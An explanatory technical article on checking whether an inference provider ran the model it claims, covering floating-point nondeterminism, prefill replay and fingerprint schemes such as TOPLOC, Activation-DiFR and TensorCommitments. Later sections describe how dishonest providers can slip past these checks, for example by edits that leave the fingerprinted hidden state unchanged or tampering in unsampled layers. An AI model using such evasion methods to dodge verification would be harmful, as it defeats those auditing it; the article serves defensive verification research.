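# Tolerance-based verification of model inference under floating-point nondeterminism

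## Why honest runs of the same model disagree

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Large language models need expensive hardware, so most users send their prompts to a company, called the provider, which runs the model and returns text. The text does not show which model produced it or under what settings. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or by quantization, and many customers would not notice. Quantization means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. Verifying inference means checking that a provider ran what it said it ran.

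The most direct way to check a provider's results is for a verifier with a copy of the same weights (the billions of trained numbers that define the model) to run the same text through them and compare the results. This tests whether the provider used the configuration it claims, meaning the weights, numerical precision, prompt and sampling settings. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. Either the provider followed the claimed configuration and every discrepancy is harmless numerical noise, or something in the configuration differed.

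Honest runs often differ in some bits, even when the same company runs the same model twice on the same prompt, so a single mismatched bit doesn't prove that a run was dishonest. Practical checks therefore accept any result within a tolerance, a set of permitted deviations from the recomputed result. The usefulness of such a check depends on how much honest runs vary and on what other deviations the tolerance would also allow. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical certificates of a correct computation, would let the verifier skip the recomputation, but they are currently too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token (roughly, per word) for a model with seven billion parameters.

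### Two reasons to check

Kimi K2 is a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released its weights for anyone to download. Many vendors sell access to copies they host, but these copies behaved differently, especially in tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run an outside program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test suite, sends each vendor 4,000 requests and scores how closely the vendor's copy matches Moonshot AI's own service in when it triggers a tool call. It uses an F1 score, which combines missed and unnecessary calls into one percentage. In the results of 15 November 2025 for the K2 0905 version, Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. The test is coarse, but it still needs a tolerance because the model picks its words partly at random. Moonshot AI's own service averaged 84% over several runs, with a low of 82.7%, and the company set the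 pass mark at 80%.

A low score can come from an honest mistake as well as from fraud, and a useful check has to catch both. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that K2 made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, compared with more than 1,200 on Moonshot AI's service. The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped a prompt-formatting setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. After repairs, the F1 score rose to 83.6%, about the same as when the official service is compared with itself. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* likewise traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings.

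The other case is Anthropic, which serves its own closed models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude in August and early September 2025. One was in the code that picks the next word on Google's TPU chips. Parts of the computation ran at 16-bit precision and parts at 32-bit, so they could disagree about which candidate was the most probable, and that candidate was sometimes dropped. On 26 August, engineers removed an earlier workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the same step's approximate search for the top candidates. (Karvonen and colleagues also attribute the stray Thai and Chinese characters that users saw to this bug, but Anthropic attributes them to another of the three, a server misconfiguration.) "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting," Anthropic wrote (quoted in Willison 2025). Benchmarks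 score the quality of whole answers, and Claude often recovered from a single bad word. A word-by-word comparison with a trusted recomputation would check for the fault directly, but because the weights are secret, only Anthropic or someone it trusts could run it.

### Generating a text and replaying it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 entries. Each token enters the model as a vector of several thousand numbers and passes through a stack of similar layers. The vectors computed along the way are called hidden states, or activations. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step multiplies the vector by large matrices. After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The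 softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by dividing e^(ℓᵢ/T) for each token *i* by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The system then samples one token from these probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding, so one would expect the same text every time.

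Inference has two phases, which *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their attention values in the KV cache. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reusing the cache and adding one entry per step. Decode is slow because each step depends on the previous token and because the hardware must read all the weights from memory to produce one token per request. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this memory traffic as what determines decode speed.

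A verifier already has the finished text, so it can use prefill replay, which runs the prompt and answer together through one prefill pass and produces the logits and hidden states at every position at once. This is faster than decoding because each weight read from memory serves many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode, while Gond and colleagues put the difference at one to two orders of magnitude. The ratio depends on how many requests are decoded together, since batching also lets each weight read serve more tokens, and this may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. By either estimate, a verifier can audit a text in a fraction of the hardware time needed to generate it.

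### Rounding

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent e and mantissa bits m, and its value is ±1.m × 2ᵉ. The exponent determines which two powers of two the number lies between, and the mantissa determines how finely the format divides that range. Seven mantissa bits give 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, and 23 bits give about 8.4 million. A number that falls between two of these values is rounded to one of them. The relevant formats are the 32-bit fp32 and the 16-bit fp16 and bf16. Most models run in bf16, which has the same exponent as fp32 but only 7 mantissa bits instead of 23.

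| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Step just above 1 | Step between 256 and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 |

The order of addition can change a sum in bf16. For example, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256 when added from the left, but 258 when the two ones are added first. From the left, the first step is 256 + 1 = 257, which bf16 cannot hold because it has only even numbers between 256 and 512. Since 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero, which is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again for the same reason. Adding the ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258, which bf16 holds exactly.

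Floating-point addition is not associative, so the grouping of the terms affects the sum. In fp32, both orders of the example above give 258, but more mantissa bits only reduce the effect and do not remove it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders changes the last bits of the result even in fp32.

In a language model, each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of thousands of terms, and normalization and attention also contain long sums. Fast implementations usually keep the running total in fp32 and round to bf16 only when they write the result to memory, so a single sum rarely has an error as large as the one in the example. But adding the terms in a different order changes the last bits of the fp32 total. If the total is near the midpoint between two bf16 values, that change can make it round to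 the other value, which differs by between 0.4% and 0.8%. The next layer then computes with the changed value. Formal rounding bounds start from the fact that the worst possible error grows with the length of the sum.

### What changes the order

Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation, that the order of addition varies with how a GPU, the parallel processor on which most models run, schedules its many simultaneous threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation for language models. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, can be written to add partial results in whatever order they arrive, but a language model's forward pass typically contains no such kernel. In an easily repeated test, the company multiplied the same two bf16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

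The batch size does vary between runs. Providers process many users' requests together to use the hardware efficiently, and the number of requests in a batch rises and falls with traffic. With a large batch, each processor core can take some of the rows and compute every sum for them from start to end. A small batch has too few rows to occupy every core, so the kernel splits each long sum into pieces, assigns the pieces to different cores and adds up the partial results, a technique known as split-K. The order of addition for one user's request therefore depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Users can't see the load on the server, so the resulting differences look random to them. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix alone, then again as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different numbers for the same row, even though each calculation gives identical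 results when repeated.

Gond and colleagues list the standard matrix multiplication and normalization kernels as sensitive to batch size, but FlashAttention-3, a common attention kernel, as insensitive as long as it does not split its sums. Some kernels add in the same order regardless of the batch, but they are somewhat slower.

Prefill replay can also change the results. When the provider generated the thousandth token, it read the attention values for the previous 999 from the KV cache, whereas a verifier in replay computes all thousand positions together. Some attention kernels process cached and new values in separate blocks, which changes how the sum is grouped. In an example from Thinking Machines with a block size of 32, 80 cached values need three blocks and 48 new values need two, for a total of five, while the same 128 values without a cache fill four. A verifier that uses prefill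 replay to save compute can therefore get slightly different numbers even with the provider's exact hardware and software.

Differences in hardware add to the disagreement. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications in fp32 with identical inputs on three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100), using NVIDIA's standard library. None of the seven produced the same bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the numbers in the result differed, though by no more than a few millionths of the output's scale. The library selects different kernels for different GPUs. Internal rounding in the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, also differs between chip generations, and NVIDIA does not document it.

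Large models also run on several GPUs at once. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large matrix and computes part of the result, then the GPUs exchange and add their parts. A provider that uses four GPUs groups these additions differently from a verifier that uses two. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more across runs on four GPUs than across runs on two, especially in bf16.

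All of these change the order of the same additions. Mixture-of-experts models can also change which numbers enter the calculation. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if the serving system caps how many tokens an expert may take, a token's experts can depend on which other users' tokens are in the batch. Two honest runs may then put the same token through different weights, and their results can differ by much more than rounding would cause.

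Some apparent noise comes from differences in the input. The standard prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that when test runs spanned midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts diverged between GPUs that otherwise showed no divergence. A verifier therefore needs the exact tokens the model received, including those the user didn't type.

### From one rounding step to another text

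Most of these differences are far too small to matter to a reader, but they can change the output when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities from two greedy bf16 runs at the token where their outputs diverged. In one run, "know" led with 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, "have" led with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know", so that run chose "have" instead.

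At temperature one, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so these figures give the gap between the logits. In the first run, "know" led by ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, and in the second its lead was practically zero. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. The figures are therefore consistent with the logit for "know" lying in that range and coming out one step lower in the second run, with everything else unchanged. If so, one rounding step moved about three percentage points of probability and changed the word.

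The same small shift in a token's logit changes its probability more when that probability is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. A small change δ in the logit moves the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is a quarter of δ at p = 0.5 and a hundredth of δ at p = 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly consistent measurements from four models run on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 and 1 varied much less. The size of the variation was similar across the models. Rounding has more chances to change a word in a text with several plausible continuations at each step than in a text with one obvious continuation.

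In the best-known demonstration, from 2025, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

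Once two runs produce different tokens, their texts rarely converge again, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues generated answers to 350 requests with an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for most requests the second difference followed almost immediately. Long texts are affected most. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, with greedy decoding. Outputs diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

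A verifier that generated its own text and compared it with the provider's would therefore reject many honest providers. Replay avoids this because the verifier feeds the provider's tokens into its own copy of the model, so both sides work from the same preceding text at each position. When a near-tie between two tokens resolves differently, it counts as one mismatch and doesn't affect later comparisons.

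*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared the hidden states of three models with four to eight billion parameters across batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. It measured the relative distance between two runs, which is the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the original vector. At the last token of the prompt, before any generated text could differ, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the hidden states by a median of 1.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% for Qwen3-8B and 0.5% for Gemma-3-4B. In fp16 the same change had about an eighth of the effect, which is consistent with fp16's three extra mantissa bits (2³ = 8). In fp32 the Llama and Qwen vectors were almost all bit-identical. In bf16, this noise changed the first generated token for 2.1% of the texts, and by token 20 the runs had different tokens for a quarter of the texts.

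Khatri found that the noise had no steady direction. Results at batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than those at 4 and 8, so a verifier cannot estimate a fixed offset and subtract it. For Gemma, changing the batch size within bf16 moved the hidden states only 11% further than switching from fp32 to bf16 at the same batch size. A verifier that looked only at this distance could not tell a change of precision from a change in batch size caused by ordinary traffic. This comparison rests on one model because the fp32 runs of the two larger models used a different GPU. Commercial servers use batches much larger than 16, and how their noise compares is an open question.

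### Why a hash of the results fails

Two parties usually check that they hold the same data by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. By design, changing a single bit of the input produces an unrelated hash, so that nobody can tamper with the data unnoticed. But if the hidden states from two honest runs differ only in the seventh decimal place, their hashes differ as much as those from two unrelated models, and the mismatch doesn't show how far apart the hidden states were. Hashing the output text also fails when 1,000 honest runs produce 80 different texts.

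Rounding the numbers coarsely before hashing them doesn't reliably make the hashes match, because some numbers will always lie close to a rounding boundary. If the rounding step is a hundred times the size of the noise, each number has about a 1% chance of rounding differently in the two runs. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter model may hold 4,096 numbers, and if they behave independently, the chance that all of them round alike is 0.99⁴⁰⁹⁶, less than one in 10¹⁷. With a step a thousand times the size of the noise, the chance is still under 2%. Where the noise is near 1% of a typical value, a step a hundred times larger is as wide as the value itself, so rounding removes most of what the verifier wanted to compare.

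Older schemes for auditing remote computers run into the same difficulty. In some, each machine logs its inputs and outputs, and an auditor replays the log on a reference copy of the program. These schemes treat any mismatch as proof of a fault, which is valid only if the program is deterministic. Volunteer computing projects could not assume this, because different processors and compilers round differently. BOINC, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, distributes scientific calculations to volunteers' home computers, and its projects often send the same job to more than one machine to catch errors and cheating. A project can supply its own comparison function, which accepts two answers as equal when their numbers agree within a tolerance. It can also restrict the copies of a job to machines of the same type, where it can expect the bits to match.

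## Fingerprints of hidden states

Exact hashes remain useful for data that should be bit-for-bit identical on every machine. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of GPUs contributed by outsiders around the world. Each contributor's machine downloaded the current weights, computed the file's SHA-256 hash (a standard cryptographic hash) and compared it with the one the trainers had published. If the two differed, the machine discarded the file as corrupted. The text these machines then generated needed a different check, because the hidden states computed while generating it differ slightly from one honest machine to the next.

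A verifier that replays a text computes its own hidden states, but it needs something from the provider to compare them with. Sending all of the provider's hidden states would take too much data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last hidden state at each position holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is a few kilobytes of text, would require sending about 8 MB of hidden states. A fingerprint is a much shorter record that the verifier can compare with its recomputed states while tolerating small differences.

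### Hashes for similar inputs

A locality-sensitive hash gives similar inputs similar codes. The usual definition uses a family of hash functions, a distance r and a factor c > 1. For a function drawn at random from the family, two inputs closer together than r get the same code with probability at least p₁, and two inputs further apart than cr get the same code with probability at most p₂, where p₂ < p₁. A practical scheme combines many such functions and counts how many give both inputs the same code.

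One simple family uses random directions, with each bit recording whether the dot product w·x with a random vector w is positive. Two vectors at an angle θ get different bits with probability θ/π. The median shift of 1.3% that Khatri measured for Llama-3.1-8B corresponds to an angle of at most about 0.013 radians. At that angle, each bit differs with a probability of about 0.4%, so two 128-bit codes from honest runs would differ in about half a bit on average. Codes for two unrelated vectors would differ in about 64 bits, because such vectors are nearly at right angles in so many dimensions.

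This tolerance weakens security. Finding a second input with the same cryptographic hash is infeasible, but many inputs close to the original share its locality-sensitive hash, and a dishonest provider can search them for a useful one.

An early scheme for language models, *SVIP* (2024), used trained neural networks to produce the code. The provider runs its hidden states through an extra network, a small four-layer transformer, and returns the result along with the text. The verifier uses this result to try to predict a label of 128 numbers, which another network computes from the prompt and a 48-bit secret. If the hidden states came from the right model, the prediction should be close to the label. The secret makes it harder for a provider to learn to forge the result without running the model.

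SVIP never requires the verifier to run the large model, but it does require training the extra networks again for each model. The experiments tested five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes of up to 7 billion. Replacing a model with a much smaller one is a far cruder change than quantization.

### How TOPLOC builds a fingerprint

*TOPLOC*, a 2025 paper by Jack Min Ong and colleagues, presents a method of the same name that needs no training. The method records a few of the largest numbers in the last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits. Every earlier step feeds into this vector, so a change in the weights, the prompt or the precision tends to alter it.

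The provider generates text as usual and keeps the last hidden state at each position. After every 32 tokens, it concatenates the 32 vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a list of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, from which the provider picks the 128 with the largest absolute values. Each has an index, which is its place in the list, and a 16-bit bf16 value.

The values take 256 bytes. Storing the indices as well would roughly double that, since each index into a list of 131,072 numbers needs 17 bits. TOPLOC instead treats each index as an x-coordinate and each value as a y-coordinate, and stores the polynomial that passes through all 128 points. Just as two points determine a line, 128 points with different x-coordinates determine one polynomial of degree at most 127, which has 128 coefficients. The provider does the arithmetic modulo a prime just below 2¹⁶ = 65,536, keeping only the remainder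 after division by that prime. Every coefficient is then a whole number that fits into two bytes, and the encoding adds no rounding errors.

The indices still have to fit into this range. The provider therefore replaces each index with its remainder after division by a number called the modulus. The modulus must leave a different remainder for every selected index, which makes the mapping injective. For example, the indices 5, 12 and 40 all leave the remainder 5 modulo 7, so the polynomial would need three different values at the same point, which is impossible. Modulo 11, they leave 5, 1 and 7, so none of them collide. The provider tries moduli until it finds one without collisions and includes it in the fingerprint. For Llama-3.1-8B, 65,536 would be a poor choice, because the same coordinate of two tokens 16 positions apart would always collide.

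Suppose the values at indices 5, 12 and 40 are 3, 8 and 6. Modulo 11, the indices become 5, 1 and 7. If the polynomial arithmetic is modulo 13, the only quadratic through the points (5, 3), (1, 8) and (7, 6) is 11 + 9x + x². At x = 5 it gives 11 + 45 + 25 = 81, which leaves 3 after division by 13. The fingerprint consists of the coefficients 11, 9 and 1 and the modulus 11. The real scheme stores 128 coefficients and one modulus at two bytes each, which comes to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. Ong and colleagues compare this with 262 KB for the full vectors of the same 32 tokens, a thousandfold reduction. Nearly all of the reduction comes from keeping one number in 1,024, while the polynomial removes the need to store the indices.

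### How the verifier checks it

The verifier replays the text in one prefill pass, lays out its own hidden states in the same way and picks the 128 largest values. It reduces their indices with the modulus from the fingerprint and evaluates the provider's polynomial at each reduced index. The polynomial returns the provider's recorded value if both sides selected the index, and an arbitrary number if only the verifier did. In the small example, a verifier that had also selected index 20 would evaluate the polynomial at 9 and get 4.

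The verifier has to compare these evaluated values rather than the coefficients, because a small change in one value can change every coefficient. If the value at index 5 had been 4 instead of 3, the coefficients would have been 2, 10 and 9 instead of 11, 9 and 1. Fingerprints from two honest runs can therefore have bytes that look unrelated and still give almost the same values at the relevant indices.

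For each index, the verifier compares the exponents of its own value and the provider's. If they match, it takes the difference between the mantissas. For example, bf16 numbers from 8 up to 16 share an exponent and are 0.0625 apart, so the mantissas of 9.0625 and 9.125 differ by one. An arbitrary 16-bit number has the right exponent only about one time in 256, so indices that the provider did not select almost always show up as exponent mismatches.

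The verifier counts the exponent mismatches and computes the mean and median of the mantissa differences. It rejects the fingerprint if any of these three numbers exceeds its threshold. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds from the spread they saw in honest runs. The threshold for exponent mismatches cannot be zero, because neighbouring bf16 values such as 15.9375 and 16 can have different exponents, and noise can also swap the 128th largest value with the 129th.

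### Why the largest values resist noise

Each number in a hidden state is a sum of many positive and negative contributions, and its rounding error depends mainly on the size of these contributions, not the size of the total. When large contributions nearly cancel, the error may be as large as the small number that remains. An error of 0.02 on a value of 9 is less than a third of a bf16 step and usually leaves the stored value unchanged or moves it by one step. The same error on a value of 0.03 could give anything from 0.01 to 0.05, and both of those have a different exponent from 0.03.

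Ong and colleagues measured this directly and found low error rates among high-magnitude values. When the exponents matched, the mantissas also differed little. The selection is fairly stable too, because very large values are few and more widely spaced than the many values near zero.

Comparing the largest values also helps distinguish different models, because a different model is unlikely to have its 128 largest values in the same positions. This does not hold for small changes to the same model, such as quantization, which shifts many values slightly. A fingerprint that keeps only the most stable values discards some evidence of those shifts along with the noise.

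### What TOPLOC's tests covered

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, which have 8 to about 10 billion parameters. To find false positives, Ong and colleagues checked honest runs across different GPUs, attention implementations and numbers of GPUs sharing the model. To find false negatives, they swapped the model, changed the prompt or lowered the precision. They report 100% accuracy, with no honest run rejected and no dishonest run accepted.

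The altered prompts simulated a provider that secretly adds instructions. One instruction was to always praise tacos, another was to recommend a particular brand of vitamins, and a third was to avoid statements about homelessness or poverty. The verifier replays the answer with the user's original prompt. Because its attention computation doesn't include the added instruction, the hidden states at later positions differ from the provider's.

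The precision test works in one direction only. A provider that claims fp32 but runs bf16 fails the check, while a provider that claims bf16 but runs fp32 passes. Suppose that the rounding errors of a bf16 run have a typical size s. Two bf16 runs with independent errors then differ by about s√2, and the tolerance must allow for this. An fp32 run has almost no error of its own, so it differs from the verifier's bf16 run by only about s and looks better than an honest one. (Khatri's comparison for Gemma points the same way, but the gap was only 11% where independent errors would have made it 41%, so the bf16 runs probably shared part of their error.)

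In the other direction, the verifier computes in fp32. Two honest fp32 runs are so close that they nearly always round to the same 16-bit value in the fingerprint. The verifier can therefore set much tighter thresholds, which a bf16 run exceeds. Failing to detect a provider that uses more precision than it claims does little harm, because the provider only raises its own costs.

A perfect score is weaker evidence that the method can detect subtler changes, because the models in the swap tests differ in every weight and an added instruction changes the model's task. Ong and colleagues list 8-bit inference and KV cache compression among the method's limitations, along with prompts on which honest runs are unusually unstable. A customer who searched for such prompts could make an honest provider fail verification.

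### Random projections

Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which draws on every number in the hidden state. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the hidden state and k is much smaller. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. If the provider's hidden state is a and the verifier's is â, the provider sends f = Pa, which has only k numbers. The verifier computes f̂ = Pâ and takes the distance

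d = ‖f − f̂‖₂,

the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the k pairs of numbers. The larger the distance, the stronger the evidence that the provider ran something else. To save more bytes, the provider can record a fingerprint at only some of the positions.

Multiplying by a matrix preserves subtraction, so f − f̂ equals P(a − â). The distance between the fingerprints is therefore the length of a − â after projection onto k random directions. On average, k random directions out of D capture a share k/D of a vector's squared length, whichever way the vector points. The projection therefore shrinks differences from honest and dishonest inference by about the same factor, which roughly preserves their ratio.

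A single projection only estimates this length. The squared distance typically varies by a fraction √(2/k) of its mean, which is 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. The precision depends on k and hardly at all on D, so longer hidden states don't need longer fingerprints. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, generalizes this result. It guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves all the distances among n points if k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. Verification can use even fewer dimensions because the verifier averages the distance over several tokens.

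Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with more honest noise than the study's 8-billion-parameter models. They pooled honest runs from different GPU setups and computed an AUC over only the range where the check rejects fewer than 1% of honest batches, scaled so that 0.5 is still chance. For 4-bit quantization of the weights, the AUC was 0.985 with two tokens and 1.000 with four. Quantizing the KV cache to FP8, an 8-bit format, was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.700 for four tokens, 0.929 for eight and 0.998 for sixteen.

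An FP8 cache takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, so a provider can serve more users on the same GPU without changing the weights. The table shows how many bytes per token each type of fingerprint needed to detect this change at a given AUC in batches of 32 tokens. For both methods, Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences and varied how much the provider recorded.

| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, both on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, served on A100 and checked on H200: Activation-DiFR / TOPLOC |
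|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needed fewer bytes per token than TOPLOC in every case. When the provider and verifier used the same type of GPU, it needed about half as many, and both methods needed less than one byte per token. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 44% to 86% fewer bytes than TOPLOC, but both methods needed far more than on matching GPUs. At the highest target, the bytes per token for Activation-DiFR rose eightyfold, from 0.375 to 30, for the same model and the same cheat. Different GPU types add noise even when the provider is honest, and the effect of the FP8 cache is small enough to be hard to separate from that noise.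 Using the same hardware as the provider therefore helps the verifier far more than choosing the better fingerprint.

Activation-DiFR plausibly has the advantage because a small change spread over thousands of coordinates affects every random projection. TOPLOC compares only the largest values, where such a change is smallest in relative terms and may be too small to change the rounded bf16 value.

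### One method, two detection rates

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report that TOPLOC detected 82.59% of dishonest runs, compared with the 100% that its developers found. The results differ because the tests contained different kinds of cheating. On the altered prompts from the original TOPLOC study, Baser and colleagues also found near-perfect detection. They then added attacks that used noise in the weights or carefully chosen edits to the text to change the answer while barely changing the last hidden state, which is what TOPLOC fingerprints.

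They also tested three ways for a provider to save money. TOPLOC caught the provider 97% of the time when it skipped layers, 73% when it replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, and 62% when it quantized the weights to 4 bits. The more closely the modified model approximated the original, the more often it passed. The overall rate of 82.59% depends on the mix of attacks tested, so it would not predict the detection rate against a real provider.

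Sources disagree about whether TOPLOC can detect quantization. Jaghouar and colleagues write that it reliably detects quantized models. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single set of thresholds for all models fails on changes as small as quantization. But when they trained a classifier on the same TOPLOC measurements, it detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from relatively few tokens. So the fingerprints contain evidence of quantization, but the verifier loses much of it by applying fixed thresholds to one fingerprint at a time. Better thresholds and more tokens would help detect quantization, but not an attack that leaves the recorded values unchanged.

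The comparison itself also warrants some caution, because the table's entries probably do not all measure the same thing. The table gives a detection rate of 0% for raw last-layer activations, although these contain everything that TOPLOC records and Baser and colleagues elsewhere call them a high-accuracy upper bound.

TensorCommitments, Baser and colleagues' alternative, covers the whole model instead of only its last layer. The provider encodes the hidden states of every layer as polynomials in several variables and sends a short cryptographic commitment, which fixes the values without revealing them. The verifier chooses some layers and entries at random only after receiving the commitment. The provider then opens these entries and the inputs that went into them, and the verifier recomputes each entry from the public weights, without using a GPU or rerunning the model. For Llama 2 with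 13 billion parameters, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds after an inference of about ten seconds, and the check took 12 milliseconds. The detection rate on the same attacks was 96.02%, compared with 67% for SVIP, whose networks took 261 minutes to train.

The commitment is exact, but the recomputed entries are floating-point numbers, so this scheme has a tolerance too. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme misses any deviation within that tolerance or in a layer that the verifier never selects. The verifier therefore has to choose layers partly at random. When it always checked the layers it considered most important, a provider that knew this could tamper with the others without ever being caught, although only 3.98% of the attacks both changed the output and escaped. When the verifier chose at random, 19.82% of all attacks escaped, and 10.62% escaped with a changed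 output. The scheme also depends on a one-time setup whose secret values someone must destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge commitments.

### When several machines share one model

Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, uses it to check machines it does not control. In the INTELLECT-2 training run, the model learned from solutions to mathematics and programming problems that contributors' GPUs generated. The contributors' software recorded the last hidden states and built the fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU continued generating, which slowed generation by about 1%. A trusted machine then checked the texts by replaying them. Contributors received rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work, and because they could not predict which texts would be checked, the trusted machine did not have to replay them all. If it checked 5% of texts, a contributor who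 tampered with 100 would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding every check.

A larger model such as DeepSeek-R1, with hundreds of billions of parameters, does not fit on one contributor's GPU. In Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), a project to generate training data, groups of machines therefore split the model's layers into consecutive stages. Each machine computed its stage and sent the hidden states to the next machine, and the last one picked the token. If the result is wrong, any of the machines could have caused the error.

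An extended method, TOPLOC v2, first checks the fingerprint from the last stage. If it passes, the verifier accepts this as evidence that every stage was honest and pays the whole group. If it fails, the verifier replays the fingerprints stage by stage from the beginning until it finds the first machine whose output does not match. It then rejects the text and withholds that machine's reward, a penalty known as slashing. The verifier starts from the beginning because an honest machine that receives wrong numbers from its neighbour also passes on wrong numbers, so only the first mismatch identifies the machine at fault.

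Checking one stage instead of all of them takes less computation in the normal case, but it assumes that tampering in an early stage will still be visible at the end. Baser and colleagues designed their attacks to avoid being visible there. A machine in the middle of the chain that adds small errors could go unnoticed if the final values stay within the tolerance, because the stage-by-stage replay would never start.

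In three days, 1,253 GPUs ranging from gaming cards to data centre hardware produced four million texts. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 slashes, a false positive rate of 0.000925% for TOPLOC, and says a check typically took one twenty-fifth of the computation of the original inference. The rate is 37 divided by four million, so the company counted every slash as a mistake. The true rate was lower if some of the 37 machines did cheat, and higher if the verifier checked only a sample of the texts. Either way, this is strong evidence that the method rarely punishes honest machines on mixed hardware. It doesn't show how much cheating the check missed, since nobody knows how many contributors tried to cheat.

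### Reproducing states and generating text

A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model produces these hidden states when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, feed it through the correct model and send a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues call this the difference between reconstructability and generation authenticity.

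In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR did not detect runs with the wrong sampling seed. At false positive rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.51 whether the verifier used one token or sixteen. More tokens did not help because the seed changes which tokens the system picks but not the calculation that produces the logits, so the hidden states contained no evidence of the wrong seed. Using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 gave the same result.

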